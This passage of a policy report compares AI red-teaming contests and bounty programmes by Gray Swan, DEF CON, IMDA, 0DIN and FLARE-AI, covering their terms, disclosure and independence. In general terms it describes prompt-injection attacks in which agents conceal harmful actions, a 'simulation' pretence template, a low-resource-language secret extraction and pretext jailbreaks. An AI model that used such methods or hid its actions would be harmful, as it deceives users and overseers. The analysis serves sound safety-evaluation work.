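Sponsors received the full set of attacks for testing their next models. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of them for a benchmark and planned a private leaderboard so that attackers couldn't copy the attacks. Neither account mentions a deadline for developers to fix anything.

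Gray Swan awarded the $171,800 to 161 people, an average of about $1,070. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI.

### Later rounds in 2025 and 2026

Developers returned for Gray Swan's next large contest, which focused on prompt injection and added the condition that the agent's final answer must not reveal that anything had gone wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios with AISI. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for a $40,000 prize pool made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

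Participants could try an attack freely and submit it for judging once they liked the result. In most scenarios, one automated judge checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and another scored its answer for concealment. Success rates would probably be lower in real use, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for.

This time Gray Swan published every model's name beside its score. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues don't name five of the nine developers (Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba) as design partners. They may have declined, or Gray Swan may never have asked them.

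The terms for sharing data also became stricter. In the spring, sponsors got the full set of attacks. This time, each partner got only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The British and American governments still got everything. This arrangement suits companies that want to learn about their own flaws without showing them to rivals. The hosts publicly released 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen, all of which had failed against every closed model.

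These restrictions matter because many attacks work on several models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their sample that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them succeeded on each one. A developer that sees only the attacks on its own models could miss a method used on another developer's model that is likely to work on its own as well.

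The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, such contests are valuable because attackers keep adapting, while a fixed set of test questions goes out of date. CAISI planned to use the data to improve its security tests.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by Beam's developer, Reflection, lists further rounds of the series up to August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners. It also describes a new three-week bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection and other developers, on agents set up as customers use them. That setup addresses a reasonable complaint about the earlier contest, which ran most models with extended reasoning switched off.

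Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 in cash and prizes for using coding agents to break into computer networks. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and AISI. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan announced in *Latest News* a $300,000 challenge with leading AI companies, which may be the bounty that Reflection describes.

Singapore has run two government challenges, though they provide less information about developers. In late 2024 its media regulator, IMDA, worked with Humane Intelligence to test four language models for bias. More than 350 people from nine countries took part, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

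The 2026 event looked for data leaks in AI applications. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports one comparison in which participants needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a secret in English, while one simple question in Khmer worked immediately. A contest that attracts mainly English speakers could easily miss such a flaw.

### How the contests compare

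| | Twitter, 2021 | DEF CON, 2023 | DEF CON, 2024 | Gray Swan agents, spring 2025 | Gray Swan prompt injection, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Twitter | AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, with the White House | AI Village | Gray Swan with AISI | Gray Swan with AISI |
| When developers joined | Developer was the host | Before the event | Before the event | OpenAI by launch; Anthropic and Google DeepMind during the contest | While scenarios were in design |
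| What they supplied | Code, prizes | Models; NVIDIA also gave prizes | Model, documentation, judges | Money, some unreleased models | Help with design, money |
| Participants | — | 2,244 | 495 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts or reports | — | 17,469 conversations | 200 reports | About 1.8 million attempts | About 272,000 attempts |
| Accepted | 5 winners | 2,702 | — | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
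| Prizes | $7,000 | Hardware worth $13,500 | $7,400 paid of $10,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Disputes | — | — | Discussion, with ombudspeople | Appeal to AISI | — |
| Model names in results | Named | No acceptance rates by company in the slides | Named | 15 named, 7 withheld | All named |
| Repair deadline | None recorded | None recorded | None | None recorded | None recorded |
| Repair shown | Tool already partly withdrawn | None | Documentation only | None | None |
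| Developers returned | No | Several joined later contests | — | Yes | Yes |

A dash means that the accounts discussed here don't settle the point.

The accepted totals aren't comparable because many successful attempts can exploit the same flaw. In the prompt injection contest, one template, which used the pretence that the agent was inside a simulation, accounted for 63 of the successful attacks in the researchers' sample and worked in 21 scenarios. In the spring contest, the five leading participants each recorded 924 unique breaks. If a unique break means one situation on one model, the maximum was 968, and all five broke nearly every available combination. A developer that paid per break would have paid for the same few weaknesses many times.

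The contests also provide a check on the Rethink Priorities estimate of one participant for every $50 in prizes. Both Gray Swan contests drew about one participant for every $86. At that rate, the hypothetical fraud bounty's $150,000 would attract about 1,700 people instead of 3,000. The DEF CON events drew one for every $6 in 2023 and one for every $20 in 2024, but their participants had already come to Las Vegas for a hacker conference.

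### Did developers fix what people found?

Apart from the changes to OLMo's model card, none of these accounts describes a flaw being fixed after a participant reported it. Developers may well have fixed some, since they had paid for the data and Gray Swan expected them to use it. But they had not promised to report back, so the public can't tell whether a company used the data to retrain its model.

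The closest to a before-and-after test comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran 2,679 previously successful attacks on a newer model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model somewhat, because the set includes attacks chosen after they had succeeded against the older one. There were at most 369 of these, since the researchers took no more than nine per model for each of 41 scenarios, so they can't explain most of the improvement.

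This doesn't show that the contest made Gemini more robust, though. Google wasn't a named design partner, and Gray Swan gave companies' attack data to partners and governments, so Google may have improved the model without ever seeing these attacks.

A host could run the same test on purpose by repeating accepted attacks on each developer's next model and publishing how the success rate changed. It would also need to repeat them on the old model, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed the second time even on the model they had originally worked on. A later failure therefore doesn't prove that the developer fixed the weakness.

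### Did partnership bring the developers in?

The record shows that leading developers will join contests run by others, but the evidence that they joined because hosts involved them early is much weaker.

The spring 2025 contest is the clearest evidence against that explanation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind became sponsors after Gray Swan had published the rules and people had started attacking the models. They may have influenced the tasks that Gray Swan added each week, but they can't have joined because of a role in the original design. OpenAI's presence might have reassured them instead, which would fit the earlier example of companies that will join only if their rivals do.

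Government support could explain participation as well as partnership could. The White House backed the 2023 event, and AISI backed both of the large Gray Swan contests. The 2024 DEF CON event had much less official help (AISI supplied some sample code), and it tested one model from a research institute. Because the big contests had both partnership and government backing, their effects can't be separated.

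Publicity probably also encouraged companies to take part. The President's science adviser spent an hour at the 2023 event, and an AI company that stayed away while eight others took part might have had to explain its absence. The spring 2025 contest was also good value for its sponsors, since the prize pool came to less than $3 per successful attack and several sponsors shared the cost. A company could find that attractive even if it had no say in the rules.

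Repeat participation is better evidence, because a company that returns knows what it is agreeing to. OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied models or money in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's models had the lowest attack success rates in both Gray Swan contests, so it had an obvious reason to return. Google's had the highest rate in late 2025, but Reflection still lists Google DeepMind as a partner in the series. Returning companies seem to find the terms acceptable, including some they negotiated, such as anonymity and control over data. This supports co-design as a way to keep developers, but is weaker evidence that it persuades reluctant ones to join.

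The companies that never joined would be the most informative, but hosts rarely publish refusals. Suppose a host invites 12 developers to help write the rules and four accept. If those four would have taken part even without helping to write the rules, the consultation did not increase participation. The published report would still look like a complete success, because all four companies that helped with the design then took part.

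A host could test this by sending six developers a draft to comment on and six others a finished set of rules, but the result would be hard to interpret with so few companies. Even if five of the first six accepted and only two of the others did, chance alone would split seven acceptances at least that strongly in favour of the draft about one time in eight. Developers also watch each other, so one company's acceptance could affect the others' decisions. Hosts could learn more by publishing how many developers they invited, at what stage, and how many refused, without naming them. They could also ask those that refused whether different terms would have changed their answer.

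## Does early partnership weaken a programme's independence?

The companies that returned to Gray Swan's contests had negotiated some of the terms. Negotiating terms helps a host recruit developers, but it can make the results harder to rely on. A developer that helps write the rules can ask the host to leave out its weakest product, use the developer's own staff as judges and keep the findings private. It can do this in good faith, with a sensible reason for each request. A host that has spent months winning the company over will find it hard to refuse.

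*FLARE-AI* separates evaluation by the company itself (first-party), by people it contracts (second-party) and by independent outsiders (third-party). A co-designed scheme starts out as third-party evaluation, but each concession to the company makes it more like second-party evaluation. People outside the scheme may not be able to tell how much it has changed.

### What developers choose when they set the terms alone

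Developers might ask a partner for terms similar to those of their own programmes. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised the terms of those programmes on confidentiality, grading and repair.

The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biological bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's is similarly broad. Neither agreement clearly allows a bounty hunter to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The warning might reach that company through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, but only if the first company passes it on.

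Both companies also grade reports against criteria that hunters can't see, so a hunter can't tell whether a rejection is fair or just suits the company. A flaw that one developer considers severe may barely interest another. Gleave's organisation, FAR AI, has found that developers listen but dispute severity, set their own dates for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act at all. Researchers without FAR AI's personal contacts at many of these companies probably do worse.

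Gleave isn't a neutral source, since FAR AI's testing work for developers gives him a reason not to offend them. An organisation like his might also get work from the independent clearinghouse that the article proposes. The article doesn't name the developers that disputed severity or specify how often they did, so that part of the complaint is hard to check. The confidentiality terms are easier to confirm because the companies publish them.

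These complaints concern programmes that developers run themselves, and an independent host might not give developers the same terms. Gray Swan's two 2025 contests are a closer test, and their results are mixed. Two of the spring contest's sponsors joined only after it had started, and Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models. Four developers helped design the later contest, and Gray Swan named every model in it but shared its attacks less widely than the spring contest's. Early involvement doesn't seem to lead automatically to more secrecy, though two contests are too few to establish much.

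Developers can also narrow a programme by deciding what counts as a flaw. The 2024 DEF CON panel, which included staff from OLMo's developer, openly excluded legal advice from the flaws it would accept. It had a good reason, but the exclusion did not change how the model behaved.

According to *FLARE-AI*, Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its bounty. It directs reports of content that breaks its policies to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's product and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Pressing it produced no acknowledgement, and the tool had nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. Someone who finds a serious flaw outside the bounty's scope may therefore have no useful way to report it.

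Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open than its biological bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is because of outside pressure after the Claude Fable 5 episode, not the severity of the risk. Another possible explanation is that people can patch software after a hacking technique leaks, but nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon. Still, the timing fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, which suggests that a host may get better terms when governments or customers are also pressing for them.

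### Evidence that would otherwise have been public

In his Rethink Priorities report, Levermore worried that people who now post jailbreaks on social media might submit them to private bounty programmes instead, leaving policymakers with fewer public examples of AI systems going wrong. He thought a programme that had this effect could do more harm than good.

Suppose 100 people each find a different serious flaw in a year. Without a bounty, 40 post theirs online and 60 do nothing. When a private bounty opens, 30 of the 40 submit their findings instead of posting them, and 20 of the other 60 submit theirs. The developer now hears about 60 flaws instead of 40, but the public hears about only 10. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a private bounty can improve a product while leaving the public less informed.

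The public's loss depends on what the host publishes later. In this example, the host receives 50 private reports. If it eventually publishes 30 of them, the public sees 40 flaws, as many as before, though later. If it publishes more than 30, the developer and the public both learn more than they would have without the bounty.

Levermore thought the same problem affected audits and red teams, probably more severely. Professional testers usually have contracts and personal relationships with the developer. An open bounty attracts many people who have neither, so some of them will probably publish anyway. This is a reasonable argument for open bounties, but it doesn't apply to private ones that require every participant to sign a confidentiality agreement. Private programmes can also be very hard for outsiders to monitor. Parsons explains that invitation-only programmes don't appear on bounty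 platforms, so the public may not know that one exists.

Confidentiality also affects who takes part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biological bounty, most reactions on the technology forum Hacker News were critical. One user had relevant interests but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum comments don't show how many capable people stayed away, but they suggest that some of the most independent-minded would, and a host would miss whatever they might have found.

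Fear of lawsuits may also make developers want to keep reports private or avoid acknowledging them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks could help someone prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, although it later backed away from it. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that liability explains its confidentiality terms.

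### Who pays the host

Hiring a bounty platform doesn't necessarily make a programme independent. Kenway, François and colleagues argued in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a 2022 report for the Algorithmic Justice League, that platforms' business models and funding tend to make their decisions, such as whether to release a report, favour the organisations under test. Those organisations typically have a right of non-disclosure, and a few platforms dominate the market.

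Kenway and colleagues interviewed the chief executive and chief technology officer of HackerOne, among others, so they heard from the industry they criticised. A platform has some reason to treat hunters well, because it has little to sell if they leave. But losing one hunter's work matters less to it than losing a large customer's contract.

A non-profit host can have the same problem. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, participating developers would fund the clearinghouse's rewards. A developer that disliked its findings could then threaten to stop contributing. Payment before launch protects the current round, but the host still needs developers to fund the next one. A charity or government could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing several years of funding, ideally enough to keep the programme running if a large developer left.

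### The case for temporary secrecy

Developers can reply, with good reason, that immediate publication would spread dangerous methods before anyone had repaired the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to use jailbreaks for troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. They agree that posting a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed is unsafe, but they want secrecy limited to a set period, usually a few months, during which the researcher can still warn governments and other affected companies.

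*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that Google's practice of respecting coordinated disclosure still applies to generative AI. However, Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, partly on the grounds that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws, since a filter can quickly learn to recognise one trick, while a general tendency to give biased answers may take much longer to correct.

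It is also hard to say when a repair is complete. A developer may have fixed its own model while the same attack still works on a competitor's. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version indefinitely. If the rules required secrecy until no vulnerable copy remained, the host might never publish anything. A fixed period of secrecy is imperfect but more useful, provided someone can still withhold the few details that would remain dangerous after it ends.

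The host can usually keep the method of exploiting a serious flaw secret and still say that the flaw exists, how severe it is and how long the developer has known about it. The need to protect the method therefore doesn't justify hiding everything else about the flaw.

### How well would the usual safeguards work?

The table compares five safeguards with the three objections to partnership and with the developers' worry about publication.

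| Safeguard | Narrow scope | Biased judging | Hidden results | Methods spreading before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy fixed in advance | No effect | No effect | Stops later changes of mind, but the policy may itself be secretive | Helps if it allows time for repair |
| Outside judges | Little effect | Strong protection if they are independent | Helps if they also control publication | Helps if they understand the danger |
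| Publication by default, with redaction | Makes gaps visible | Lets others compare decisions | Strong protection | Depends on how simple the method is |
| Reasons for rejection | Makes gaps visible | Makes bias easier to detect | Partial protection | Little effect |
| Right to publish after a deadline | Helps if it includes excluded flaws | Limits the value of an unfair rejection | Strong protection | Remains a risk if repair is late |

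A disclosure policy fixed in advance is worth having, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have such policies, and their bounty hunters know before they start that they may never be able to publish. The policy therefore also needs to say when secrecy ends, and the host needs to make the policy public. Kucenko and colleagues reviewed five bias bounties and could establish the disclosure terms of only two, run by Twitter and a non-profit called Bias Buccaneers. Both let participants publish after a set time. The terms of the other three, run by the US Defense Department, Humane Intelligence and Bugcrowd, weren't clear from public information.

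Outside judges can stop a developer from underrating flaws in its own product, but they still have to apply the scope they are given. Independent judges may also be scarce, because many people who understand these systems have worked for AI companies or tested models for them. Mozilla's AI bounty, 0DIN, bars bounty hunters who have a business relationship with the vendor they are reporting on. A joint scheme could apply the same rule to most of its judges and require the others to declare their interests. It could also publish grading criteria detailed enough for a specialist to check a decision, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend.

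OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is a precedent for redaction. It included examples of dangerous prompts and answers with some details removed. Levermore warned that any rule allowing selective publication also gives developers an excuse to withhold results. He wanted judges to give public explanations, which would make that excuse harder to use.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms. This should work well when an attack depends on a long string of odd characters, because a general description won't reproduce the string. It works less well for simple tricks. In the invented fraud bounty, for example, the hunter succeeded by presenting requests as staff training, so even a one-sentence summary would reveal the method. Until the repair deadline, the host would have to describe the kind of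 harm without the method.

Published reasons for rejection let readers see what a programme is missing, although they don't widen its scope. If the host has rejected 40 reports of the same harm because the rules exclude it, the developer would have to defend that exclusion in public or change it in the next round.

A right to publish after a deadline gives the hunter the most protection and probably speeds up repairs. *FLARE-AI* cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders made software companies release patches much faster. Software vendors can often patch faster than AI developers, so the effect may be smaller for AI.

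The right to publish should also cover rejected reports. If a developer says a jailbreak is harmless, it has no good safety reason to keep the hunter quiet, so the host could let the hunter publish straight away. A developer that understated a flaw's severity to avoid paying a prize would then lose the period of secrecy. The host would need an exception for reports it rejects as duplicates, since the original flaw may still be dangerous.

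A hunter who publishes after the repair may have trouble proving that the flaw existed. Most commercial models run on the developer's computers, and users can't always tell when the company changes a model. *FLARE-AI* notes that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw after its repair. The host should therefore keep its own record of the outputs, including the model version and date, instead of relying on the developer's.

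Publication can also harm the person who found the flaw. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a workshop whose participants feared that crediting a bounty hunter for finding bias against queer people could reveal the hunter's sexuality or gender identity. Hunters should therefore be able to publish anonymously.

None of these five measures can stop a developer from narrowing the scope before launch. Participants in the same workshop worried that a platform's community guidelines might also narrow the scope by preventing queer people from reporting biases, because of how some platforms treat discussion of sexuality. Nobody has to ask for such an exclusion, and a host might not notice it. A host could invite affected groups to comment on the rules, and publish every exclusion a developer requests, with the reason. It should also let hunters report excluded flaws elsewhere.

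### 0DIN pays without asking the vendor

A host can run a bounty without developers' permission and so avoid negotiating scope with them. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* traces this approach to 2002, when the security company iDefense launched the first public security bounty covering all vendors. TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative followed in 2005. HackerOne and Bugcrowd later made it easy for companies to receive reports directly, instead of through an intermediary that bought reports of flaws in any vendor's products.

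0DIN applies the older model to AI. It accepts reports about widely used models and applications from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, whether or not those companies have agreed to take part. Its terms, which it updated on 2 October 2026, set out how a report proceeds:

1. The hunter sends a short summary and the names of the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay.
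2. If the hunter submits the full details, 0DIN tries to check them within two weeks. The hunter must keep them confidential during this time.
3. If both sides sign a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days and tries to contact the vendor. The vendor can choose to receive the full report.
4. The hunter must then stay silent until 0DIN publishes.

This is quite close to Gleave's suggestion of agreeing a price in advance, although the hunter has usually found the flaw already. 0DIN also pays for duplicate reports. If three people report the same low-severity flaw worth $500, the first gets $500, the second $250 and the third $100, provided nobody has already disclosed it. A hunter who suspects that someone else reported the flaw first therefore still has a reason to report it privately.

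0DIN's publication rules differ between applications and models. If a prompt injection makes an application leak data, the vendor gets up to 120 days to repair it before 0DIN publishes. If 0DIN can't reach the vendor after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. 0DIN sets no deadline for flaws in a model itself. It publishes once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, so the vendor can't block publication and the hunter can't insist on it. A jailbreak that keeps working on one popular model could therefore stay private for years.

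0DIN also has a commercial interest in the reports. On Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, it promotes a scanner that tests chatbots for weaknesses and draws on the work of thousands of researchers. The scanner gives 0DIN a reason to collect good attacks, but it may also give 0DIN a reason to delay publishing them, because an attack that nobody else knows about may be worth more. There is no evidence that 0DIN does this, though a fixed deadline for publishing model flaws would remove the suspicion.

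0DIN is independent of vendors, but its largest reward is for extracting a model's parameters, which mainly threatens the developer's property. According to its scope page, this pays at least 15 times as much as a guardrail jailbreak. Its terms rate jailbreaks anywhere from low to high severity, which could mean up to $5,000, but they refer readers to the scope page for more up-to-date information. Even at $5,000, a jailbreak would earn less than parameter extraction.

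0DIN can't promise that a vendor won't suspend a hunter's account either. Only the vendor can make that promise, so hunters have to rely on whatever protection the vendor already offers. The main practical advantage of a joint scheme is that the vendor can make this promise as part of the scheme. That could matter more than the prize to a hunter whose other research depends on the same account.

### FLARE-AI sends one report to many recipients

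In 2026 Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a working version of part of the shared reporting system that *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* had proposed the year before.

They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, including four forms for reaching developers, several incident databases, and channels run by security coordinators. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, eight had some way of coordinating with other organisations, and three accepted anonymous reports.

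The developers' forms follow a telling pattern. Three of the four, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, take reports of security vulnerabilities and offer a route to public disclosure. The fourth is OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content. It is the only one of the four meant for safety incidents and the only one without such a route. Developers have therefore accepted publication as normal for security faults without extending it to the flaws that a safety bounty would look for. (Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, a partial exception, opened after the survey.)

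FLARE-AI lets someone report any kind of flaw in any company's system. The reporter first answers questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports of that material and directs people to the proper authorities instead. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions come next. The reporter can then download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, so the reporter decides who sees the report.

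The design process is evidence about partnership. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and one came from the Frontier Model Forum. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people. One of the paper's authors also works at Google.

Consulting developers early evidently didn't force the team to narrow its reporting system. The team kept every type of flaw in scope, including the jailbreaks and harmful outputs that several of the consulted companies exclude from their own bounties. Companies that receive reports wanted more detail, while people who file them wanted a shorter form, so the team settled on six required fields and up to 30 in total. Developers got some of the extra detail they wanted, such as the reporter's country, which helps them comply with local laws. But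 the team stopped requiring contact details so that people could report anonymously.

FLARE-AI doesn't require developers to pay reporters, repair flaws by a certain date or even reply to reports. Developers mainly get better-organised reports, so they had few reasons to resist a broad scope. The consultation shows that developers and independent researchers can design a reporting system together, but it doesn't show that developers would accept the same scope if each valid report cost them $10,000. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but the team hasn't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

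| | Invented joint scheme | 0DIN | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's consent | Needed before launch | Not needed | Not needed to send a report |
| Flaws accepted | Those in the agreed scope | Listed flaws in widely used models and applications | Almost any flaw or incident |
| Payment | Up to $10,000, plus bonuses | $500 to $15,000 | None |
| Who judges | Five people, two nominated by developers | 0DIN | Each recipient |
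| Publication | After a repair deadline of at most 135 days | Up to 120 days for applications that respond; no deadline for models | The reporter decides |
| Protection from suspension | Agreed with developers | Whatever the vendor already offers | Whatever the vendor already offers |

Open reporting could also reach companies that would never join a bounty. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no disclosure channel. An outside service can still try to contact those companies, though it can't make them answer.

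A host could combine these approaches by sending each valid report from a joint scheme to an outside coordinator on the same day it tells the developer. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated software fixes among vendors since 1988, and FLARE-AI can already send reports there. No developer would then have the only copy, and the coordinator could contact other affected companies if the host came under pressure to keep quiet. Developers might reasonably object to sharing biological techniques so widely. For reports containing such techniques, the host could send the coordinator only the date, the severity and the names of the affected models, and share the method only with the few people who need it to fix the problem.
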